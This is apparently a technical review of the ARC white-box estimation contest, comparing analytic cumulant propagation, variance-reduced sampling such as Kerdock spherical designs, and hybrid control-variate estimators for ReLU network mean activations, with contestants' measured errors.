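| Warm-up | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
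| Phase 1 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Phase 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The normalized error is about 4.4 times smaller in Phase 2 than in the warm-up, close to the predicted factor of 4. In Phase 1 it is 7 times larger than in the warm-up, less than the factor of 16 that the conjecture allows.

### Analytic entries at depth 32

Plain sampling needs about 670 samples to reach a normalized error of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Covariance propagation takes about as much compute as 385 forward passes, so it is still slightly more efficient at the Phase 1 shape. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the contestants' write-ups, Henry later compared the two methods at equal compute and found that they performed about equally well.

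Covariance propagation uses only 0.6 percent of the budget and, unlike sampling, cannot use the rest to improve its accuracy. It would score about 6 × 10⁻⁶, while sampling scores about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Tracking higher cumulants doesn't solve this. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, the basic and factorized versions with K = 3 would take 1.7 and 2.0 times the Phase 1 budget. The contestant hyojun_kwon found that the error of ARC's K = 3 code grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth doubled from 4 layers to 8, 16 and 32. The last factor is larger than the 8 that the conjectured formula implies. The K = 4 code ran out of memory.

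The table shows official Phase 1 results for four entries built on analytic propagation, with plain sampling for comparison.

| Entry | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pscamillo | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| keenanpepper | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Henry | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

All four did worse than plain sampling. pscamillo found that covariance propagation makes the final means about 0.8 percent too large, and that multiplying them by 0.992 cuts the squared error to about a third. Nobody has derived this correction from theory. keenanpepper trained a propagation rule on 499,000 random networks, and found after submitting that the rule's most elaborate component, which took 61 percent of the compute, had almost no effect on the estimates.

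Team Puffi kept cumulant propagation with K = 3 but replaced its one-number summary of the fourth-order cumulants. Using an idea borrowed from cosmology, the team rebuilt these cumulants at every layer from at most four patterns of change in the covariances. In the team's own tests on 30 new networks, the error was 77 percent lower than with factorized K = 3. It was also 48 percent lower than with factorized K = 4, using about 1/200 of the computation. This is the strongest evidence from Phase 1 that analytic methods can still improve at this depth, though the entry's official score was 2.6 times that of plain sampling.

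### The error floor

Several contestants reached the same limit on accuracy. amalgonim found that the Gaussian formula for a neuron's mean activation leaves a squared error of 8.6 to 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the last layer, however much compute is used to estimate the pre-activation's mean and variance. Henry measured a similar error, 1.16 × 10⁻⁶, for the last layer's calculation alone, starting from true means and covariances.

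A third-order correction with true cumulants lowers the floor about tenfold, to 8.9 × 10⁻⁸, and a fourth-order one lowers it to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Higher orders make the estimate worse, which fits Wu and colleagues' expectation that the expansion for ReLU does not converge at a fixed width. Some contestants reported no benefit from the third-order correction. *A technique census of Phase 1* traces several of these reports to a wrong sign in the formula.

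The analytic entries lost because the earlier layers pushed their errors well above the floor. The floor itself doesn't explain the loss, since an estimator that reached it with 10 percent of the budget would score about 9 × 10⁻⁸, seven times better than plain sampling.

### Henry's diagnosis and repair

Henry looked for the source of the error by replacing parts of the calculation with true values at every layer. Plain covariance propagation had a squared error of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ at layer 32. Using the true means reduced this error to 1.64 × 10⁻⁶, while using the true covariances with estimated means increased it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

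So the error reaches the output mainly through the means, and errors in the covariances partly cancel it. Correcting only the covariances removes this cancellation. The contestant trim_qewas found the same effect when using true variances made that entry's estimate 8.5 times worse. hyojun_kwon suggests that errors in the means build up because, with He initialization, each layer passes them on at about the same size and adds more.

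This also explains why a correction can work for one layer and fail for the whole network. Corrections based on the true third and fourth cumulants reduced the single-step squared error in the means from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. When Henry applied them at every layer, the final error rose from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵.

His solution was to fit the corrections to the errors that the running calculation makes. For each layer in turn, he

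1. ran covariance propagation on 40 training networks up to that layer, with the corrections for all earlier layers already in place,
2. fitted 16 coefficients that bring the resulting means and covariances closer to the true ones, and
3. fixed those coefficients and moved on to the next layer.

The procedure follows DAgger, a method from robot learning in which a controller trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Henry calls the result trajectory-calibrated because each correction accounts for the path of the calculation so far.

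On 56 networks not used in the design, the 512 coefficients reduced the error from 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. The corrections use cumulants estimated from 4,096 sampled inputs, so the method is not purely analytic. Henry attributes about half of the remaining error to noise in this sample. When he tried to reduce the noise with a filter, the final error doubled because the filter introduced a small consistent bias that the layers amplified.

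The entry's official score rose from 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ in August, when AIcrowd began to count double-precision arithmetic as twice as much compute and rescored earlier entries. A sampling entry by Henry scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷.

### Third-order propagation in Phase 2

*Everything we tried* (2026), by a contestant using the name 504aldo, describes the best-documented analytic entry of Phase 2. On 10 September the entry ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. It had a squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ and used 25 percent of the budget, for a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The contestant estimates that plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, which would make the entry more than 200 times as efficient.

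The entry is a version of factorized cumulant propagation with K = 3. The published algorithm would take 3.7 times the budget for networks of this shape, mainly because every ReLU layer adds a contribution to the third-order cumulants, and all later layers have to update that contribution. 504aldo first rearranged the algebra so that each update takes four large matrix multiplications instead of about seven. This reduced the computation to half the budget and the error to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

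The next improvement came from the fourth-order cumulants. The augmented version of K = 3 tracks a matrix of them, which required too much computation here. 504aldo found that the off-diagonal part of this matrix is close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with one multiplier per layer. This approximation halved the error with almost no extra computation. 504aldo fitted the multipliers on eight public networks and has no proven explanation for the pattern.

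Later versions halved the compute again while keeping the error nearly constant. They stored older layers' contributions in compressed form and multiplied matrices faster with the Strassen–Winograd method, which the organisers confirmed is allowed.

504aldo also lists 25 ideas that failed, with measurements for most of them. Some of these show which information the calculation needs.

| Idea | Result | Explanation |
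|---|---|---|
| Ignore one earlier layer's contribution to the third-order cumulants | Error about 4 times as large | Every layer's contribution still matters at the output |
| Keep only third-order cumulants with a repeated neuron | Error 45 times as large | The next layer's values depend on cumulants of three different neurons |
| Add each neuron's own skew and fourth cumulant to covariance propagation | Error stays at 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | The dependence between neurons is missing |
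| Calculate the fourth-order matrix in full | Error 9 percent smaller, for at least half the budget | The approximation already provides most of the benefit |
| Learn a correction to the final estimates | Error about 1 percent smaller | The available features hardly correlate with the error |
| Use double precision | No improvement | Rounding is not the source of the error |

The problem with the second idea is that the matrix multiplication after each ReLU step mixes all the cumulants together, so those without a repeated neuron affect the result one layer later. The idea is tempting because the ReLU step itself uses only the cumulants with a repeated neuron.

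A search of about 25 papers also produced no usable method. According to 504aldo, this is because the theory of finite-width networks averages over weights, which makes third-order cumulants vanish, and work on networks with fixed weights stops at covariances.

On the same day, the leading entry, by marius_binner, had an error of 1.71 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16 percent of the budget, for a score of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Its method is unpublished, but 504aldo believes it represents the cumulants differently, because no compression of the older layers' contributions would let 504aldo's own method use so little of the budget.

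### Public and final standings

These rankings are provisional. AIcrowd runs each submission on 50 public and 50 private networks, and the leaderboard shows only the public results. The prizes depend on a separate test, in which the organisers will run up to two submissions per team on new networks. They explained this after marius_binner asked, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, about an entry whose FLOP count varied only on the public networks. Programs tuned to the public networks should lose their advantage in the final test.

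Two entries with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ led the public board of Phase 1 until a final rescoring removed them. No published method could account for their accuracy, and *A technique census of Phase 1* gives no reason for the removal. ednacob, whose method is also unpublished, then took first place with a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than plain sampling.

The held-out test for Phase 1 was still in progress when AIcrowd announced Phase 2, and a search in early October 2026 found neither its results nor a list of winners. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October, and one contestant says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The organisers plan to correct reported errors in the FLOP counter and rescore the affected entries before the final selection, so the public ranking may still change. The ranking also contains duplicates. After 504aldo released the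 code, another contestant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts.

### Language models as contestants

ARC encouraged the use of language models, partly to find out how far they can get on a research problem with a clear numerical target. Many contestants relied on them heavily. Claude wrote Henry's code, proposed experiments and drafted his report. It also wrote all of 504aldo's estimator code. keenanpepper lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, and the survey of Phase 1 is partly the work of a language model. Only one of the write-ups the survey covers states that no language model helped with the writing.

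Most of the diagnoses above therefore rest on experiments that a model helped to design or run, and few have been checked independently. Several teams found, using different code, that errors in the means and covariances cancel, so this finding is among the better supported. 504aldo's rule for fourth-order cumulants is less settled. Another contestant tested it and found that it held almost exactly at the first layer but explained under 5 percent of the variation at layer 15. 504aldo replied that the test had used a different set of fourth-order cumulants, and corrected an error in the published description of the rule.

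## More efficient ways to sample

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws each input independently, without using what we know about the input distribution. The coordinates have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations, and x is exactly as likely as −x. A finite sample has these properties only approximately. With 5,000 inputs, the average of each coordinate typically differs from zero by 0.014, and such deviations cause errors in the estimate of the network's average output. Variance reduction means choosing or weighting the samples so that some of these properties hold exactly.

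As before, gains are relative to independent sampling with the same number of forward passes. The matching sampling principle requires mechanistic estimators to perform as well as these better sampling methods too.

### Antithetic pairs

Every function is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

$$f(x)=\frac{f(x)+f(-x)}{2}+\frac{f(x)-f(-x)}{2}.$$

Antithetic sampling runs the network on both x and −x and averages the outputs. The odd part of the network's function cancels, so it causes no error, but N forward passes give only N/2 independent pairs. If the even and odd parts have variances V_even and V_odd, the squared error changes from (V_even + V_odd)/N to 2V_even/N. Pairs therefore help only if the odd part has more than half of the variance.

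For a single ReLU neuron with a standard Gaussian input z, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, the write-up of contest submission 324497, calculates that the odd part has variance 0.25 and the even part 0.091, which gives a gain of about 1.9.

The gain from antithetic sampling shrinks with depth. The inputs x and −x activate opposite neurons in the first layer, so their activations there are orthogonal. Two independent inputs are already almost orthogonal before the first layer, and their activations after it have a correlation of 1/π. The correlation of an antithetic pair after each layer is therefore about the same as that of two independent inputs one layer earlier. Both correlations approach 1 with depth, so the difference between them fades.

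We can calculate how much variance each polynomial degree contributes in wide networks by applying the correlation function C once per layer and expanding the result in powers of ρ. This theory is less reliable for the contest's 32-layer networks of width 256, so the last row uses shares measured on eight networks, taken from *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong* (amalgonim, 2026).

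| ReLU layers | Odd degrees | Degree 2 | Even degrees from 4 up | Gain from pairs | Gain if degree 2 also causes no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 3% | 1.9 | 15 |
| 2 | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 62% | 27% | 12% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 32 (measured shares) | 56% | 18% | 26% | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Direct measurements of the gain from pairs at 32 layers vary widely. Submission 324497 had a gain of 1.33 on 100 networks, while amalgonim found 1.007 on 24. *A technique census of Phase 1* lists a third result of 1.14, close to the 1.13 that the measured shares imply. Much of this spread is probably noise, because errors differ greatly between networks.

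### Matching the covariance

Antithetic pairs give the sample a mean of exactly zero, but its covariance matrix still differs from the identity. Whitening fixes this with a linear transformation. Take one input from each of the m pairs as the rows of a matrix X, and factor their covariance as

$$G=\frac1m X^{\mathsf T}X=LL^{\mathsf T},$$

where L is lower triangular. Replacing X with X(Lᵀ)⁻¹ changes the covariance to L⁻¹G(Lᵀ)⁻¹, which is exactly the identity. The sample average of every quadratic function is then exact, so the degree-2 part of the network causes no error either. The method needs at least as many pairs as the network's width, because G otherwise has no inverse. In submission 324497, whitening added less than half a percent to the cost of the forward passes.

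The write-up gives the squared error in the last layer for each step, measured on the same 100 networks with 32 layers.

| Method | Inputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | none | 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Independent sampling | 5,000 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Antithetic pairs | 5,000 | 8.81 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whitened antithetic pairs | 5,000 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whitened antithetic pairs | 10,000 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ |

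Whitening cut the error by a factor of 2.1, and the two devices together by 2.8. This is more than the maximum of 1.9 implied by the measured shares. The official scores, which come from a different set of networks, imply a total gain of 2.2 over plain sampling. amalgonim found a gain of 2.00 ± 0.32 from whitening alone, so a factor of about 2 seems a safe estimate at this depth. The table of shares suggests a gain of up to about 4 on the standard test networks with 4 hidden layers. That would offset part of cumulant propagation's advantage over plain sampling on those networks, which was a factor of 10 to 100.

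The whitened sample of 5,000 inputs was 20 times as accurate as covariance propagation but took about 13 times as much compute. Covariance propagation takes as much compute as about 385 forward passes. Whitening would not have been possible with so few passes, because they make only 192 pairs, fewer than the width of 256.

The lengths of whitened inputs vary slightly less than those of truly Gaussian inputs. We estimate that with 10,000 inputs this difference shifts the estimated means by about 0.005 percent and accounts for only a thousandth of the squared error.

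### Length and direction

ReLU networks without biases have a property that makes part of the average exact. Doubling the input doubles every activation, and in general M(cx) = cM(x) for any c > 0. Write a Gaussian input as x = Ru, where R is its length and u is a unit vector in the same direction. The length and direction of a Gaussian vector are independent, so

$$\mathbb E[M(x)]=\mathbb E[R]\;\mathbb E[M(u)],\qquad \mathbb E[R]=\sqrt2\,\frac{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac n2\big)},$$

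where Γ is the gamma function. At n = 256 the average length is about 15.98. It is therefore enough to average over directions, with every input scaled to this length. The argument fails for networks with biases, and for GELU or tanh.

Fixing the length removes little error, because Gaussian vectors in 256 dimensions nearly all have the same length. For one output, write M(x) = R g(u). Its variance is

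$$\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]=\mathbb E[R]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[g(u)]+\mathrm{Var}[R]\,\mathbb E[g(u)^2].$$

The second term is the contribution of length. Since E[R²] = 256 and Var[R] is about 0.5, this term is about 0.2 percent of the mean square output. In a wide network with 4 hidden layers, 32 percent of the mean square is variance, so length accounts for 0.6 percent of the variance. With 32 layers the outputs vary much less, and length's share rises to about 5 percent. Fixing the length there can give a gain of at most about 1.05, and amalgonim measured 1.014.

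*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (by the contestant skibidi toilet, 2026) attributes a gain of 1.45 to the exact length factor, but that comparison also introduced antithetic pairs. The calculations above predict a gain of about 1.2 for the two together, mostly from the pairs, so any large gain has to come from choosing better directions.

### Quasi-Monte Carlo

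Quasi-Monte Carlo methods use points that fill space more evenly than random ones. *Lattice Rules for Quasi-Monte Carlo* (L'Ecuyer, 2017) uses the usual formulation, in which the average is an integral over a unit cube and each source of randomness is a coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. Here the cube has 256 dimensions, and the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function turns each uniform number into an input coordinate. For smooth functions of a few variables, the typical error with N points can fall almost as fast as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for independent points.

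A Sobol sequence constructs its points from binary digits so that many equal-sized boxes each contain the same number of points. Randomly scrambling the digits keeps this balance and makes each point uniformly distributed. Using this quasi-random method, Wu and colleagues found a gain of around 1 to 10 on networks with 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers. The possible gains from removing low-degree errors in the table above span a similar range, which suggests that Sobol points mostly remove those errors.

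A randomly shifted lattice is simpler. Its k-th point is

$$u_k=\mathrm{frac}(k\,g+\Delta),\qquad k=1,\dots,N,$$

where g is a fixed vector, Δ is one random shift, and frac drops the whole-number part of each coordinate. For any fixed k, the shift makes u_k uniform on the cube, so each input has exactly the right Gaussian distribution. The points depend on one another, but an average of terms with the right expectation is still unbiased. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means*, by the contestant evaaaz, checks this with 60 random shifts and finds no significant bias in any of 64 final-layer neurons.

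The error depends heavily on the fixed vector g. In *Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation*, Kiraz (2026) used the fractional parts of the square roots of the first 256 primes and got a squared error of 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ with 20,000 points on 32-layer networks. Given the output variance of 0.0405 in *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results*, independent sampling would have an error of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 1.9 times as large. With another standard choice of g, based on a generalized golden ratio, the error was 2.09 × 10⁻⁶, no better than independent sampling.

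Other gains measured at this depth are similar, at 1.73 for amalgonim's lattice and 1.91 for a Sobol estimator with antithetic pairs. Combining these methods with the earlier ones does not multiply their gains. When Kiraz replaced half of a 27,000-point lattice with mirror images of the other half, the error rose from 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁶. The lattice had probably already balanced much of the odd part, so the mirror images mainly reduced the number of distinct points. amalgonim likewise found that a lattice adds nothing to a whitened sample, with a gain of 0.97 ± 0.07.

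The error also falls no faster with more points than it does with independent sampling. Across four official submissions of amalgonim's lattice-based entry, the squared error was proportional to N^(−1.01 ± 0.03), where N is the number of points, compared with N^(−1) for independent sampling. The contestant used only a tenth of the budget because a local test of three runs had suggested an exponent of −0.89, although the difference from −1 was within the noise.

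The kinks of the ReLUs cause much of the variance that remains with a randomly shifted lattice, but some contestants improved on the lattice by choosing directions on the sphere. The contestant evaaaz attributed the remaining variance to the kinks, and therefore considered the lattice to be at the practical frontier of accuracy per FLOP for unbiased methods.

### Spherical designs

A spherical t-design is a finite set of unit vectors over which every polynomial of degree t or less has the same average as over the whole sphere. A set of antithetic pairs is a 3-design if the vectors have equal lengths and their covariance matches that of the uniform distribution on the sphere. A 5-design must also be exact at degree 4, and such sets are hard to find in high dimensions.

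Several Phase 1 entries used a 5-design in 256 dimensions that comes from Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes. It consists of the vectors in 129 orthonormal bases and their negatives, which gives 2 × 129 × 256 = 66,048 points. The bases are mutually unbiased, which here means that any two vectors from different bases have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16. One is the coordinate basis, and the vectors in the other 128 have only entries of ±1/16.

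We can check one degree-4 polynomial by hand, the fourth power of the first coordinate. Its average over the sphere is 3/(n(n + 2)). The coordinate basis gives 1/n, which is far too large, and the other bases give 1/n², which is too small by a factor of about 3. But in the full set the errors cancel exactly:

$$\frac1{129}\cdot\frac1{256}+\frac{128}{129}\cdot\frac1{256^2}=\frac{3}{256\times258}.$$

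amalgonim had argued that exactness at degree 4 requires at least 718,229 points. The argument compares the number of independent degree-4 polynomials, each of which imposes an equation, with the 255 adjustable numbers per point. The Kerdock design needs less than a tenth as many points because its symmetry satisfies many of the equations at once.

Estimators usually rotate or shuffle the design at random for each network, in case some of its points line up with the weights. A uniformly random rotation makes the estimate unbiased. skibidi toilet instead uses random permutations and sign changes of the coordinates. These do not guarantee an unbiased estimate, but the paper found no measurable bias over 8 networks with 32 orientations each.

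On matched networks, skibidi toilet measured a variance per point of 0.0420 for independent Gaussian inputs, 0.0290 for random antithetic pairs of fixed length and 0.0185 for the Kerdock design. The design therefore reduces variance by a factor of 2.3 relative to independent inputs and 1.57 relative to the pairs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that, in a separate implementation, switching from a mixture of quasi-Monte Carlo estimates to the design improved the score by a factor of 1.53.

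The contest scores also reflect reductions in computation unrelated to the choice of points. With ordinary matrix multiplication, the design used 99 percent of skye_nygaard's budget. Strassen–Winograd multiplication reduced this to 64 percent without changing the error. skibidi toilet also skipped neurons that rarely turn on, and reached a squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ on 100 new networks with 41 percent of the budget. The resulting score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ is about six times better than that of plain sampling. The points and corrections to the early layers account for a factor of about 2.4, and less arithmetic accounts for the rest.

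A small mistake in one of those corrections can multiply such an estimator's error. skibidi toilet rescales the second layer's pre-activations to give them exactly the right variance. Points with the average Gaussian length have a squared length of 255.5 instead of 256, so the variance needs a correction of 0.195 percent. In a controlled experiment, applying this correction twice made the final squared error 4.2 times as large. The second application changes the scale of the activations by about 0.1 percent. Since the mean activations are typically close to 1, this adds a squared error of about 10⁻⁶, several times the estimator's total error.

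Using only part of the design is a poor way to save compute. skibidi toilet found that using 97 of the 129 bases made the error 1.44 times as large, while the smaller number of points explains only a factor of 1.33. skye_nygaard found that the error falls roughly as the number of bases to the power −1.2, though this estimate comes from an archived local test.

According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, Team Puffi found that adding the coordinate basis to the other 128 bases reduces the error by 19 percent, while the contestant ely2sh found a reduction of 0.9 percent. The smaller figure is more plausible, because the exponent of −1.2 predicts a 0.9 percent reduction for going from 128 bases to 129.

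### How close the design is to optimal

skibidi toilet claims that almost no set of the same size can do better. The argument uses the sum

$$S_6=\sum_{u,v}(u\cdot v)^6$$

over all ordered pairs of points, including each point with itself. A smaller sum means a smaller degree-6 error, averaged over all orientations. Each point contributes 1 when paired with itself and 1 when paired with its negative, and no other term is negative. Any set of 66,048 points that contains the negative of each point therefore has S₆ of at least 132,096. The Kerdock design has 132,354, only 0.2 percent more. At degrees 2 and 4 the corresponding sums are exactly at their theoretical minimum.

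This proof covers only one degree at a time, but the same argument works at every higher even degree. In wide random networks, the squared error is a sum over degrees with nonnegative coefficients, so no degree can contribute negatively to offset a worse sum at another. On average over such networks, no equally weighted set of this size that contains the negative of each of its points can improve on the Kerdock design by more than about 0.2 percent.

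*A technique census of Phase 1* describes a stronger result by the contestant kaileh57, which also covers rules with unequal, nonnegative weights and points that do not come in opposite pairs. For infinitely wide networks with 32 layers, no such fixed rule with at most 66,048 points can improve on the design by more than 0.0233 percent. The proof depends on a computer calculation with rigorous error bounds, which kaileh57 has published for others to check. skye_nygaard declined to rely on an earlier certificate of this kind because nobody had reviewed it independently.

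skibidi toilet also writes that only 36 percent of the variance lies at degrees the design integrates exactly. This figure describes the variance that remains after antithetic pairing, which has already removed the odd part. Of the original variance, about 78 percent lies at those degrees, in line with amalgonim's measurements. The gain is 2.3 rather than 4.5 because pairing halves the number of independent evaluations. Integrating degree 6 exactly as well would take at least 2,861,952 points, 43 times as many.

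These optimality results all concern fixed sets of points, chosen without looking at the network's weights. A rule adapted to each network could do much better. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes an experiment in which the contestant andrei_bulzan used the true answer to choose different weights for the 129 bases for each network. This removed 96 percent of the error, and weights fitted to some outputs kept 82 percent of that reduction when applied to others. Without the true answer, the best weights andrei_bulzan could find removed about 1 percent of the error. The first-placed entry on the public Phase 1 board, by ednacob, has a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of what the Kerdock entries achieve. If that result holds up in the final test, the entry must use something other than a fixed set of this size with nonnegative weights.

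## Estimators that combine sampling with analysis

Sampling has only random error and analytic propagation has only systematic error, so a hybrid estimator can use one to reduce the other's error. It can correct sampled outputs with an analytic calculation, sample most layers and calculate the rest analytically, or average a sampling estimate with an analytic one.

### Control variates

Let Y be one output of the network on a random input, and let Z be a simpler function of the same input whose mean m we know exactly. If Y and Z tend to rise and fall together, a sample in which Z averages too high probably overestimates Y as well. We can correct for this by averaging

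$$Y-\beta\,(Z-m)$$

over the sampled inputs. The subtracted term has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β. With β = 1, we sample only the difference Y − Z and add the known mean of Z. The variance per sample is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z),$$

which is smallest at β = Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Z). There it equals (1 − r²) Var(Y), where r is the correlation between Y and Z. A correlation of 0.95 leaves 1 − 0.9025, or 0.0975, of the variance, so each sample is worth about ten. A correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of only 1.33. The function Z is called a control variate.

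Müller, Rousselle and colleagues say in *Neural Control Variates* (2020) that the method's core challenge is finding a function that approximates the original well and is easy to average. For a ReLU network, an obvious candidate replaces every ReLU with its best-fitting straight line, which makes the output an affine function of the input whose mean is easy to calculate. In *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026), the contestant radiant-allomancer measured this function's correlation with the true activations on five networks. The formula gives the gains from these correlations.

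| Layer | Correlation r | Gain 1/(1 − r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 1.07 |

radiant-allomancer had set a minimum correlation of 0.95 and dropped the idea. A weaker control can still be worth using if it takes little compute, but a 7 percent gain leaves little to pay for it.

Better sampling methods also remove much of the error that such a control would correct. A linear control has no effect with antithetic pairs, because its values at x and −x already cancel. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant qi_zhang5 found that a linear control gave a gain of 1.42 with independent samples but only 1.04 with Sobol points. Polynomial controls of degree five or less have no effect on the Kerdock design, because the design already averages them exactly.

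### Controls inside the network

A function closer to the output should correlate with it better. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), the contestant hyojun_kwon uses the activations of a middle layer ℓ, which the forward passes compute anyway:

$$\hat\mu=\bar a^{(L)}-B^{\mathsf T}\big(\bar a^{(\ell)}-m^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The bars denote sample averages, and B is a matrix of regression coefficients that predict the last layer from layer ℓ. The true mean of layer ℓ is unknown, so m^(ℓ) is an estimate from analytic propagation. An error of δ in m^(ℓ) biases the final estimate by Bᵀδ.

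This limits how deep the control can be. At layer 1 the mean is exact, but the gain is only about 1.2. Using the true mean of the second-to-last layer would give a gain of about 110, but the analytic mean is so inaccurate there that the result is worse than plain sampling. hyojun_kwon found the best results at around layers 5 to 8, with a gain of 2.39 when estimating B from half of the samples and testing it on the other half.

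In *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, Liston separated the two effects by running the same control with an analytic mean and with a nearly exact one. Without a control, the squared error on his 30 networks was 1.93 × 10⁻⁶.

| Control layer | Squared error, analytic mean | Squared error, nearly exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.79 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.57 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 18 | 1.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ |
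| 24 | 1.90 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ |

At layer 24 the control could remove 45 percent of the error, but with the analytic mean it removes less than 2 percent.

An inaccurate mean also changes the best strength for the control. For a single control with N samples, adding the squared bias β²δ² to the sampling error and minimizing gives

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)+N\delta^2}.$$

More samples make the bias a larger share of the error, so the control should be weaker. Liston's tests fit this, with the best strength he tried falling from 0.55 with 30,000 samples to 0.40 with 60,000.

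A middle-layer control can also improve one of the best sampling methods. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 1 by combining the Kerdock design, a structured set of input points, with a fitted control at layer 9. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the control reduced the squared error by 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 8 to 26 percent).

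### Sampling first, then calculating

radiant-allomancer's submission 317660 samples the first 31 layers and calculates the last. For each network it

1. runs about 5,500 lattice points through the first 31 layers,
2. mixes the sampled means and covariances with 5 and 10 percent, respectively, of the values from covariance propagation,
3. computes the last layer's means with the Gaussian formula for ReLU,
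4. adds corrections for skewness and kurtosis, which are the third- and fourth-order terms of cumulant propagation with cumulants measured from the samples, and
5. adds a learned correction.

The table follows successive versions on 100 public networks.

| Change | Squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First version, with independent samples and a Gaussian last layer | 9.88 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Mix in analytic means | 8.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 15% |
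| Use lattice points | 6.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |
| Correct for skewness | 6.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| Add a correction learned from 48 networks | 4.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| Learn it from 200 networks, with an extra input | 4.73 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% |
| Correct for kurtosis and retune | 4.54 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |
| Add two terms to the learned correction and adjust the compute | 4.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 7% |

Measuring the skewness was essential, because an earlier attempt that carried only each neuron's own third cumulant from layer to layer lost about 98 percent of the true skewness. Most of the skewness comes from third cumulants that involve several neurons.

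The Gaussian formula itself reduces sampling noise very little. For a neuron whose pre-activation has mean 0 and variance 1, the plain average of N activations has variance 0.341/N. Putting the sampled mean and variance into the formula gives about 0.330/N, which is 3 percent less, and adds bias. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a test by Henry in which an analytic last layer in another sampler gave an error 1.35 times that of the plain average.

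radiant-allomancer claims a score 6.3 times better than plain sampling, but the comparison uses a sampling score of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. That is close to what sampling scores on the warm-up round's 8-layer networks. On Phase 1 networks it scores about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the submission's 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ is about 1.4 times better. Submission 324497 reached almost the same squared error, 4.18 × 10⁻⁶, with whitened antithetic inputs alone, apparently on the same 100 networks. All the analytic and learned parts of submission 317660 therefore achieved about as much as a better choice of inputs.

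Switching to analysis earlier would not help at this depth, because over much of the range of possible switching points the estimate has the full noise of sampling and most of the bias of analysis. hyojun_kwon tried sampling the first k layers and calculating the rest from the sampled moments. The sampling noise was about half that of full sampling at k = 1 and equal to it by k = 8. The analytic bias hardly changed until k was about 12 and disappeared only after about 24.

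### Learned corrections

The learned correction in submission 317660 is a linear formula with 14 terms, including powers of α, the ratio of a pre-activation's mean to its standard deviation. radiant-allomancer fitted it to random networks whose averages were known from 10 million samples each. The first version was fitted to noise-free inputs and removed 60 percent of the bias in offline tests, but it made the submission worse. In the submission, some of those inputs are noisy because they come from only 5,500 samples. Fitting the formula to equally noisy inputs solved the problem, because the fitted formula then put less weight on unreliable inputs. Replacing the formula with a small neural network gave slightly worse results.

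Liston's experiment had shown that the mean of the control layer was the bottleneck, so he used a learned correction for it. A recurrent network with 51,842 parameters, trained on thousands of random networks, predicts the error of the analytic mean at layer 22. He excluded the difference between the sampled and analytic means from its inputs, because a model that copied this difference would move the control's mean to the sample average and leave the control nothing to correct.

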